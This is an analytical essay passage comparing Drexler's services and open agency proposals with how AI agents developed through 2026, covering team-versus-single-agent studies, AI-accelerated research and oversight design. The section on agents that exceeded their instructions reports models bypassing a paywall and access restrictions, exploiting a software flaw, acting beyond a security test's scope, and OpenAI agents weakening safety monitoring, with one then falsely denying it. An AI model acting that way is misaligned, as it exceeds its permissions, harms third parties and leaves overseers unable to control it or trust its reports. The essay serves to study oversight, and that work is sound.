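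If eleven agents each handle five transactions in a 55-transaction ledger, they need ten handoffs. On these figures, they have about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, compared with about 3 per cent for a single agent. The handoffs add a substantial risk of error, but this is smaller than the risk from the confusion they prevent.

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with a real model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the ledger got longer and how much accuracy was lost at each handoff. From these measurements they predicted that splitting the work would start to give better results at about ten transactions. The divided system did succeed more often at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the crossover point remains a prediction. They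 also tried only one task and one model.

Their model explains why theorists had reached opposite conclusions. A summary can't contain more information than the material it summarises, so an agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read can't do worse than a team whose members pass each other summaries. Real AI systems don't make perfect use of what they read, so dividing the work can help them. The case for unified agents becomes stronger as AI systems get better at handling long material, and a task that has to be divided today may not have to be in two years.

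### Measurements of one agent against several

Since 2025, researchers have often compared one language-model agent with a team of agents on the same tasks. These experiments measure how much a system gains or loses when its designers divide the work, and much of Ngo's argument depends on the size of that effect. They don't compare Drexler's services with Bostrom's superintelligence, because a team may consist of copies of one model under a single coordinator, and the lone agent stops when the test ends.

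*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined debate with a coordinator. All the systems had the same tools, instructions and overall limit on computation.

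| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's result, so the best team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent, which hides large differences between tasks. A financial question is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, whereas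 a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Ngo and Drexler were each right about some tasks, but neither could predict which ones.

The results also suggest that teams help less as models improve. When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to reduce performance. If that holds, better models will remove the benefit of dividing work among agents for more and more kinds of task. Kim and colleagues treat the effect as a tendency rather than an established fact, because the evidence weakens once they account for having only six sets of tasks. Teams may also remain useful because people give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time.

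Checking helped, but much less than in the calculation above. Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose members worked separately made slightly more. If checks removed only that share of failed handoffs, ten handoffs would all succeed about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without checks.

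Many reports that teams do better don't control for computation. A team of five produces at least five attempts at an answer, and a single model that makes five attempts and takes a vote also does better than one that answers once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies to check for this. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over a single model with several attempts. In one of the studies, single attempts were right 67.0 per cent of the time and five agents in debate 71.5 per cent, but a simple vote among five separate attempts reached 74.7 per cent. On average, the teams in the nine studies did about four percentage points worse than single models with several attempts or a matched budget. However, six of the studies were sceptical audits, so the average is weak evidence about teams in general.

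Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment that bears on Ngo's essay example. Five copies of a small language model had to choose the best of four candidates. Each copy saw some evidence that favoured the wrong candidate and only part of the evidence that favoured the right one. The five copies could discuss the choice, but they chose correctly only 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. Every copy mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6 per cent of cases. Stronger models would presumably share more, but the experiment shows how badly a system can do when the information it needs is spread across several parts.

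People can sometimes divide a job far better than software does. Anchan and Sen describe a study in which a single model that answered several times beat six automated team designs on almost every task, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a lot of material to read, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated teams failed. This counts against Ngo's expectation that structures people understand will lose to structures that machines find for themselves, at least on that task and with the methods of the time.

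### The price of a team

A single agent usually costs less, but a team of agents can perform better on some tasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research assistant in which a lead agent divides a question among several others that search in parallel. It reports that this team outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by giving each agent part of the list, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

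The team also used far more computation, which developers measure in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Willison (2025) quotes figures of about 15 times the tokens of an ordinary chat for teams and 4 times for single agents, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. Much of the team's success may therefore have come from the extra computation. The design can still be useful, because a single agent can't always put so many tokens to good use. Anthropic considered it a poor fit for tasks in which the agents need to share context or depend heavily on one another, including most programming.

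Results with newer models are similar. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a programming test, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Scores differed significantly only for Sol at medium reasoning effort, and letting a single agent think for longer was often a reasonable alternative to using a team. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subordinate agents, and giving the main agent information as it needs it, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. This advice resembles Ngo's point about shared faculties.

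Collections of services can also have the advantage. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used roughly four times as many input tokens as the team, because it reread the instructions for every role at every step while each team member read only its own. Accuracy with GPT-4.1 was almost the same, at 65.5 per cent for the single agent and 66.1 per cent for the team. A company that runs the same narrow tasks millions of times has good reason to prefer specialised services, and such tasks were Drexler's original examples.

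Some jobs are too big for one agent. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of agents had written in a little under two weeks with about six billion output tokens. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, says that a proof this large and interconnected is beyond any single agent. Early attempts with several agents also failed, because the agents lost track of their progress and repeated each other's work. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of every statement still to be proved and how the statements depended on each other.

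*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result with a newer model. The run took 30 hours, compared with eleven days for the September attempt (Imperatrice, 2026, *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*). Mathematics of this kind suits a collection of services unusually well because every part of the job has an exact statement, and a program can check each finished part without trusting the agent that wrote it. Errors therefore don't build up from one handoff to the next.

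The November team also had the feature that worried Ngo. The work was divided among 1,000 agents, but one of them led the other 999, and no person directed them. The job was bounded and the agents worked under several layers of safety controls, so the team was far from a superintelligence with its own goals. But if its owner gave it an open-ended goal, a team organized this way could pursue that goal as readily as it could a theorem.

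## How AI development since 2019 compares with the services model

The thousand agents that checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem all ran on one general-purpose model. Drexler had expected AI systems to work together on large jobs, but he had pictured specialised systems rather than copies of one model. Much of what has happened since 2019 likewise fits the services model only in part.

Drexler's forecast is hard to score because he seldom made predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. Some that came true are also weak evidence for his model. He assumed that researchers would keep using deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and they did, but most informed people in 2019 would have predicted the same. The model can be tested meaningfully only where the single-agent picture led people to expect something different from what Drexler expected.

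### One general model for many jobs

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had missed foundation models. He had read it as predicting that developers would train a new system for each task, using only as much computation as the task required. On that reading, automation would spread slowly through the economy, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate.

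That made sense when training was cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but it makes much less sense when a system needs about 10^25 arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately. Barnett illustrated the difference with invented prices, in which automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the shared model. With a shared model, companies could therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

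Barnett didn't expect the change to be instant, because generality is a matter of degree. He guessed that models able to automate almost all human work would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as models barely able to automate a few valuable tasks. The transition would be rapid at the low end of that range, but might not be at the high end.

Barnett also expected a few companies to dominate. He estimated that a company that trained its models with a hundredth of the leader's computation would have practically no customers. Most AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models, so a fault in one base model could appear throughout the economy. He thought that the ease of controlling a few developers might roughly offset this danger.

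Faults shared between AI systems weaken the checks that Drexler relied on. Suppose three systems review plans and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent of dangerous plans. If they descend from one model and have the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 10 per cent.

Some readers thought Barnett had criticised an impression of the report rather than its text. One argued that Drexler had never predicted an industry of many small developers, recalling him saying that all the services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. Another pointed to Drexler's example of a translator, which has broad knowledge but a narrow job. Barnett replied that his point was about the cost of automation, which developers could now spread across tasks, and that it updated the model rather than contradicting it.

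Foundation models improved one part of Drexler's design. In the report, a request that no existing service covers goes to a slower system, which may have to train a new one. With a foundation model, a written instruction is often enough. Barnett still saw a reason for some specialisation, since large models are expensive to run and a translator doesn't need the abilities of a chief executive. He expected companies to adapt a general model to a task and then shrink it as far as the task allowed.

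### Whether a million copies are one system or many

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter objected that the existence of many copies didn't favour Drexler, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a leading advocate of the single-agent picture, had always expected a powerful AI to copy itself. The commenter thought it more important that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, with no factions among them. AI could have developed into a market of modular services, but in 2023 there were three big laboratories with three big models.

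Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service that didn't plot with its other copies to achieve long-term goals. The commenter attributed this to how OpenAI chose to sell the model, and expected developers to turn such models into agents by placing them in programs that let them act and letting them keep learning after release. Barnett added that instructions can give copies different values, and that nobody had yet watched large groups of copies work together. He compared the models to human assistants, who are highly general even though human work is still divided among specialists. They discussed making bets and revisiting the question in two years.

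More than three years later, the commenter was clearly right that developers would build agents. The evidence on whether copies behave as one system is mixed. Copies can coordinate very well when a program can check each part of the work, as in the Fermat project. But the five copies of a small model in the previous section's experiment failed badly because they didn't share what each had read.

The two were partly arguing about different properties. A million copies of a model share any fault from training, so they resemble one system in that respect. For coordination they are more like many systems, because each copy lacks whatever the others have read since they started work. Whether the copies pursue one goal depends on their instructions and on any goals they acquired in training. The services model requires only that tasks be separate, but its safety argument is much weaker if all the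 tasks go to systems that fail in the same way.

### Drexler's review after four years

Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023. He concluded that its abstract model fitted events "quite well", although the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

Drexler counted his forecast that AI could predict human approval as a success, because language models can do it. A system that consulted such a model would learn that people don't want happiness through compulsory brain surgery. He added that most AI nightmares involve felonies, so consulting the law would also help. The forecast did succeed, but predicting approval answers only part of Bostrom's worry. The AI in Bostrom's story about the electrodes hides its plan because it can predict that its sponsor would object. Developers also have to get a system to do what it predicts people would approve of.

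Drexler also found it reassuring that language models had learned so much about the world from text, with little or no need to act in it. He thought that training models for particular tasks would be less hazardous than having them acquire general knowledge and skills through extensive trial and error. Companies have since trained general models to act as agents, which weakens that reassurance.

Drexler also made concessions in the review. Language models showed that a single network could contain a wide range of functions. He said this significantly but not decisively undercut his argument that a unified system would be more complex than a collection of services. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

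Drexler's most serious concession was that language models could attempt the worst behaviour of imagined agents "regardless of rational considerations". His argument about bounded tasks explains why a system that rationally pursues its task would have no use for extra power. But a language model can also play a character and, if given tools, act out the character's plans. The argument doesn't apply to a model imitating an ambitious person, because the model doesn't need a reason to want power.

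The review openly acknowledges all this, yet in nearly every section it finds that the conceptual model holds up. That should make a reader a little suspicious, because a model that fits both a world of specialised systems and a world of a few general networks doesn't predict much about which will appear. Its advice about how to organise AI may still be good, but that has to be judged separately from the forecast.

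### How companies built and sold AI in 2026

By 2026 a few companies were selling general models that customers used in many different roles. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes using the best of them in *Import AI 441* (2026). Clark set several research agents to work before going for a hike. They read thousands of papers and wrote reports on subjects including solar panel prices and the history of seat belts in cars. Each report would have taken Clark about a week. Another agent built a search system for the newsletter's archive in under an hour.

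These were bounded tasks that Clark chose, so the arrangement is close to the one Drexler described. However, Clark also planned to build "lieutenant" agents that would hand out work overnight, and he expected agents to act increasingly on a general impression of what their user wanted. An agent that decides for itself what would be useful is harder to describe as a service.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) claims that AI has developed in the direction the framework anticipated, and describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature". According to the essay, systems with many components have become dominant, orchestration has become central, and so-called agentic workflows mostly organise work on particular tasks.

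Whether this is right depends on what counts as a system with many components. If any model that works with a search engine, other tools and a program to run them counts, such systems plainly dominate. But that definition also includes a single agent that does a whole job on its own, so people who expected unified agents can cite it as support too. If only a team of models with different roles counts, the claim is doubtful. Drexler cites an article from February 2024, and the more recent comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results for teams.

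The claim holds up better for the way people use the models. Developers in 2026 trained a model and then deployed a fixed version of it in thousands of roles, which fits Drexler's separation of learning from performing better than it fits a single continuous agent. Drexler himself used a general model for a bounded job when he wrote his essay, which draws together 27 earlier articles. He had Claude pick out and summarise the main ideas while he directed the revisions and edited the result.

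Selling general models also leaves customers to decide what agents should do. In the 2019 services model, each business would acquire AI tools for its own functions. A reader of Barnett's post doubted that this arrangement would stay peaceful once the tools were general, since people were already trying to get GPT-4 to earn money without supervision. A defender of Drexler could answer that most such attempts fail because so many other people are trying the same thing. The reader was more worried about crime. If models help fraudsters more than they help banks detect fraud, competition among services won't keep the two sides in balance.

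Products on sale also give an incomplete view of the industry. The companies keep stronger models for their own use. According to a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also devote something like 10,000 times as much computation to running AI as an outside user has. Much of that computation goes into AI research, where Drexler expected the most important changes.

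### AI research that speeds up AI research

In 2023 Drexler noted that the fast, self-reinforcing automation of research he had predicted had not yet happened. By late 2026 there was evidence that it had begun.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

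The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of data and method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
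| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, AI's share would be about two-fifths of the work. This estimate is rough because AI's share takes time too and test scores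 don't rise in proportion to research effort, but it shows that the pace can nearly double while people still do most of the work. That fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers reported "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. The public figures also concern tasks with clear answers, on tests that the best models increasingly complete in full. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how well these figures apply to more complicated work. METR found no obvious bottleneck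 that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

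This is the strongest evidence for the 2019 forecast. The acceleration came from people using AI throughout a company's development process, and METR's findings don't include a system that rewrote itself. In January, Drexler had questioned the idea of "self" improvement by asking where the self was supposed to be. Critics can reply that Anthropic uses models from one family to help build the next members of that family. If people gradually drop out of the process, a fault in the current model could affect how it designs, trains and tests its successor, even though no single copy changes itself.

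METR's experience is a little discouraging for Drexler's hope that people could oversee such research from outside the loop. METR had unusual access and weeks to study the data, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Human supervisors who disagree about how fast the research is going may struggle to say when it should stop.

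### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The case for services also depends on whether agents keep to their bounded tasks. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described agents that went beyond what anyone had asked of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. The company judged the real-world effects to be minimal. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote totals during one of the assignments, an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. On 20 October, ABC News reported, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.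 One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The most serious incidents happened in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against misuse. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

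There is a good case for blaming the way people set up the tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four earlier cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. This suggests that the worst behaviour was rare outside badly controlled tests, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because many of the models in those records may have had no opportunity to do anything similar.

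Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributes the test incidents known by then to poor operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". That wording poses a problem for Drexler, who expected narrow tasks to be safer.

The incidents are easier to interpret with his scoring rule in mind. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing a job, has a 40 per cent chance of finishing within the rules, and could raise that to 90 per cent with a forbidden shortcut. Its expected score is 4 if it obeys and 9 if it doesn't. If monitors catch the shortcut half the time, the penalty has to be more than 10 before obeying gives the higher expected score. The deadline doesn't change this, because the shortcut is useful before then. A bounded task therefore removes the reason to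 gather power for later, but it can leave a strong reason to break the rules during the task.

On this reading, most of the incidents are evidence that developers bounded the tasks poorly. Drexler argues that a bounded system has no reason to collect resources for use after its task ends, and none of Anthropic's four October categories describes an agent doing so. OpenAI's cases are more worrying, because weaker monitoring would help with almost any goal and the company couldn't explain why its agents had sought it.

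Drexler's defenders can't blame every failure on a forgotten restriction, because then no failure could count against the services model. Drexler's expectation that a system would lack skills unrelated to its task was also wrong for foundation models. For example, Claude could get past a website's restrictions during a statistics project because the model that analyses data is also good with software.

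Developers therefore have to use external controls to impose many of the limits that Drexler expected specialisation to provide. They can restrict what an agent can access, have other systems monitor it, and require approval before it does anything serious. The UK institute, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests.

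## Open agency: separate systems that plan, judge, act and monitor

In *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023), Drexler proposed imposing outside limits on what AI systems can do through the way people organise the work, instead of relying on specialised training as he had before. In an open agency, different systems propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results, while people choose which plans to pursue. A unified agent does all of this inside one opaque process.

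The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. People state a goal, with limits such as a budget and a deadline, and give it to several models as a prompt, the written request that a model responds to.
2. The models draft different plans.
3. Other models look for faults in the plans and compare them.
4. People choose a plan with the help of these assessments.
5. Systems with bounded tasks carry out the plan in small steps.
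6. Independent systems monitor the results and report on them, so that people can revise the plan.

Image generators already worked like the second step. A user asks for a picture, gets several and throws most of them away, and the model gains nothing if the user keeps one rather than another. Drexler thought planning could work the same way.

He meant the procedure for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which already require many people with different skills to work together over a long time. A single agent can drive a car or play a board game efficiently, and he saw no great danger in that.

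### Roles instead of specialised services

The basic unit of the 2019 report was the service, which Drexler expected to lack skills that its task didn't need. The basic unit of an open agency is a role, which consists of instructions, information and permissions. Drexler stresses that dividing labour doesn't require dividing competence, so one very capable general model could fill any or all of the roles. Similarly, an accountant and an auditor may have the same training, but they have different duties and report to different people.

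*Role Architectures*, an article Drexler published in March 2023, argues that dividing up work a single model could do alone gives people transparency and control, and that the same model can help design the roles as well as fill them. A new role may need only a new prompt. If it needs further training, developers can spread the cost over many copies. This answers much of Matthew Barnett's objection about the cost of training a separate system for each task.

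The article also addresses the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the repeated finding that simple, general methods beat carefully designed systems. Richard Ngo had used similar evidence against the services model. Drexler replies that the lesson is about how developers build and train networks and implies little about how people should use them, since people can still give a general model narrow prompts.

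That is true, but the lesson may also apply to how work is organised. A model trained on whole jobs might arrange them better than its users would. The comparisons of teams with single agents also showed that dividing a job can lose information, a drawback of separate roles beyond the extra computing time that Drexler counts. He would be happy for models to propose the arrangement, as long as people could understand it.

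The move from services to roles also has a drawback for safety. A general model that checks invoices can still write malicious software and deceive people, so safety depends on what its role permits and on whether another system would detect such behavior. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, but the cheapest way to fill every role is with copies of one model, which may all miss the same errors. Using models from different developers would help, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

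### A water treatment plant

Suppose a town of 40,000 people needs a plant that can turn river water into 10 million litres of drinking water a day. The council sets a £30 million budget and a three-year deadline, and requires the water to meet legal standards all year. It sends this request to several planning models.

Two of the plans look promising. The first uses settling tanks, sand filters and chlorine. It would cost £24 million to build and £1.4 million a year to run. The second uses fine membranes that remove more of the dissolved material. It would cost £29 million to build, and £2 million a year to run because pushing water through the membranes takes a lot of electricity.

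A critic model receives both plans and the river's monthly records, but not the reasoning behind either plan. It finds that the first plan is flawed because it uses the average amount of dissolved plant matter in the river, but the amount doubles in autumn. Chlorine reacts with this matter to form trihalomethanes, which the law limits to 100 micrograms per litre. The critic estimates that the treated water would contain 70 micrograms per litre on average but 140 in autumn.

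The planning model adds carbon filters to the first plan, which would now cost £27 million to build and £1.6 million a year to run. Over 20 years, the first plan would cost £59 million and the second £69 million. The second needs less land, however, so the council still has a real choice. It chooses the first plan and keeps the remaining £3 million in reserve.

One system now prepares detailed drawings, while another collects bids from builders but has no authority to sign contracts. The council releases the money in stages. A monitoring system reads the invoices, test results and site reports, and it reports directly to the council.

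In the eighth month the monitor reports soft ground where the settling tanks are supposed to go. Stronger foundations would cost £2.5 million, nearly all of the reserve. The council pauses that part of the work and asks for alternatives. A planning model produces a plan to move the tanks to firmer ground for £0.8 million, a critic checks the new pipe routes, and the council approves the change. The expected construction cost rises to £27.8 million.

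No system in this example had a reason to defend the original plan. But the outcome depended heavily on a critic having the monthly records and checking them. A council without a water chemist would probably have approved the flawed plan.

### Correcting an agency and understanding its plans

Drexler claims that an open agency makes it easier to correct AI systems, understand their plans, stop them from seeking power and align them with what people want. Readers of his post raised objections to all four claims.

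He argues that a unified agent may resist correction by defending its goal against change, whereas a planning model takes its goal from a prompt that people can rewrite. One reader objected that the goals of systems with many parts can also be very hard to change, even when the parts are replaceable, as in companies, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies.

Another reader saw a resemblance to the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed duties and follow written rules. Weber's officials also have salaries, careers and posts for life, which give them reasons to protect their department. A model that drafts one plan and then starts afresh has no such reasons, but the people who run the agency do. An AI system might too if it keeps its memory between jobs or was trained to get its plans adopted.

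Drexler also argues that plans in an open agency are easier to inspect, because the systems that carry them out must be able to interpret them. The plan therefore exists outside the model that drafted it, and people can reject it if the explanation is poor. The first reader answered that unified agents would probably write out their plans as well, and that a written plan doesn't prove that its author is honest. Researchers would also need to examine what happens inside the network while it drafts the plan. A defender of Drexler accepted that the instructions for a large project might run to terabytes, so other AI systems would have to check most of them.

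Choosing between plans also gives the people in charge less influence than it seems to. A choice among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits of information, so the council's choice between two plants conveyed one bit. Another reader pointed out that even a choice among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a single plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. If people instead compared the four billion plans two at a time, and the models used each answer to improve the next pair, the answers would convey up to two billion bits. The reader therefore advised Drexler to emphasise feedback over selection.

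The advice seems right, because in the water project the council's written requirements and the critic's report about autumn shaped the plant far more than the final vote did.

### Budgets and the drift of the whole

Drexler repeats his 2019 argument that a system given a task with a budget and a deadline has no reason to seek power. A reader asked what would stop developers from putting the same limits on a unified agent. Nothing would, but in an open agency a separate system can hold the money and check the deadline, so the limits don't depend entirely on the restricted system behaving well.

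Other readers worried about the competition Drexler wants between components. One expected immense pressure on them to obtain larger budgets. A defender replied that there was also strong pressure towards honesty, because lies leave a record and people will stop using a model they catch lying. The defender added that users could ask ten or twenty other models the same question and compare the answers. The critic answered that this did not address the worry, which was about the system as a whole even if none of its parts would lie.

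This can happen even with honest cost estimates. Suppose five models each propose a plant that would really cost £27 million, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £2 million. The lowest of the five estimates will average about £24.7 million. A council that always picks the cheapest proposal will therefore overspend by about £2.3 million on a typical project, even though no model lied or tried to get more money. Over the years, the council will also favour whichever models tend to underestimate.

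Monitors can correct this error by comparing estimates with final costs. They are less likely to detect a gradual change in something that nobody measures, such as how often the planning models suggest projects that don't need more AI.

The same difficulty affects Drexler's claim about alignment. He contrasts a dominant agent, whose goals people may have only one chance to set, with a collection of systems that people continue to develop and direct. A reader replied that a generally intelligent open agency might also give people only one chance, and mentioned harmful corporations made up of good people. An open agency gives people more opportunities to notice a mistake, but these help only while people still have the power to act on what they notice. Drexler warned that stopping dangerous agents in a world of agencies might take more cooperation than people can easily achieve.

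### Slow decisions and ordinary firms

An open agency is slower than an agent that acts without asking for approval. One reader doubted that it could respond quickly enough to a hostile AI, or do most commercial work cheaply enough to be worth using. A defender of the proposal suggested letting a model of human preferences evaluate the plans, so that the process could run in real time. This would need perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware, which a company might accept if a serious failure could bankrupt it. The reader had assumed that people would make each decision, and withdrew the objection about speed.

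But real people are supposed to make the important decisions. In *Role Architectures*, published a month later, Drexler describes choice as "a human function" and has AI systems evaluate and explain the options. The defender's version gains speed by removing these human decisions, which were meant to keep people in control.

How much this delay matters depends on the job. A council that takes two weeks to choose between water plants adds about 1 per cent to the length of a three-year project, but a company under cyberattack may have less than two minutes to respond. The company could decide beforehand which responses its systems may use without approval, though it would then be choosing a policy rather than each action.

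Another objection is that the model adds little to what organisations already do. Programmers were using AI to write code in 2023, and a reader asked what Drexler's details contributed beyond giving an organisation better tools. Drexler largely agrees that the pattern is ordinary. He notes in the original post that people already use AI this way to plan a trip, for example, and he claims that the approach also works for much larger tasks.

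The model is easier to adopt because it is familiar, but Drexler leaves out most of what an engineer would need to know. He doesn't say how many faults the critics have to catch, how different they must be from the planners, or when the monitors should be able to stop the work. A firm whose AI systems do most of the work would need these details, while an ordinary firm can get by without them because its employees work at human speed and have some common sense.

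### Short tasks and lasting memory

*Role Architectures* argues that imperfect models might be good enough if their roles are narrow. Chatbots with millions of users had misbehaved badly when some users set out to provoke them. Drexler attributes this partly to the chatbots' role, since a public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types. A model that only checks foundation designs receives a narrow range of inputs and can produce a narrow range of outputs. Developers can therefore aim for acceptable behaviour in that role, which is much easier to achieve than acceptable behaviour everywhere.

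Drexler wants agencies to carry out plans in small steps and review them as they go, as the council does with its staged payments. This should also limit the damage from any single mistake, so that agencies can use models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious errors. It works only for mistakes that people can reverse. A design that leaks a toxic chemical into the river could do permanent harm in one step.

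He also recommends episodic tasks, in which a model begins each job in the same state and keeps no memory afterwards. Such a model can still make long-term plans. It may need only an hour to draft a plan for the next 20 years, and it doesn't have to keep running for those 20 years or have goals for that period.

Some work requires memory. For instance, an engineering system might add its designs to a shared library for later systems to build on. Drexler suggests storing such information in a form that people can read and audit, but admits this may reduce performance. In a footnote, he describes a careless alternative in which companies let models read the internet while people post the models' outputs there. The models would then have a memory that nobody had designed or could easily inspect.

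The software that became popular that spring combined the roles that open agency separates. AutoGPT, released at the end of March 2023, repeatedly prompted a language model to set itself tasks, carry them out and decide what to do next, so one process did the planning, the acting and much of the judging. A reader of the February post asked whether such programs sometimes behave like unified agents, and whether they would become common, as they clearly had by 2026.

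AutoGPT had the advantage of keeping its goals and notes as ordinary text. Some safety researchers saw a chance to combine this with Drexler's model. Their designs would separate planning from action and memory from reasoning, and let people pause the program and correct its text before it continued.

Companies have since adopted many of the roles but often leave out the step where a human chooses. The thousand agents that checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a division of labour, but an AI system led them. The benefit of separate roles is also lost if a system can change the settings of its monitor, because the monitor is then no longer independent. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

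### Later versions of the pattern

Drexler renamed the idea the "AI Agency Architecture" in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), though he remarks in a note that the concept is so general it shouldn't need a name. The architecture has four tasks: proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. This version puts more emphasis on competition. Planners compete to write good proposals and critiques, advisers compete to identify problems, and the systems that carry out the work compete on reliability and cost. Overseers check budgets, milestones and compliance with the law.

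By June 2025, Drexler had also changed what he meant by specialisation. In his online series *AI Prospects*, he wrote that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". He kept the word he had used in 2019, but a system whose specialised role is to be a generalist still has all its general abilities.

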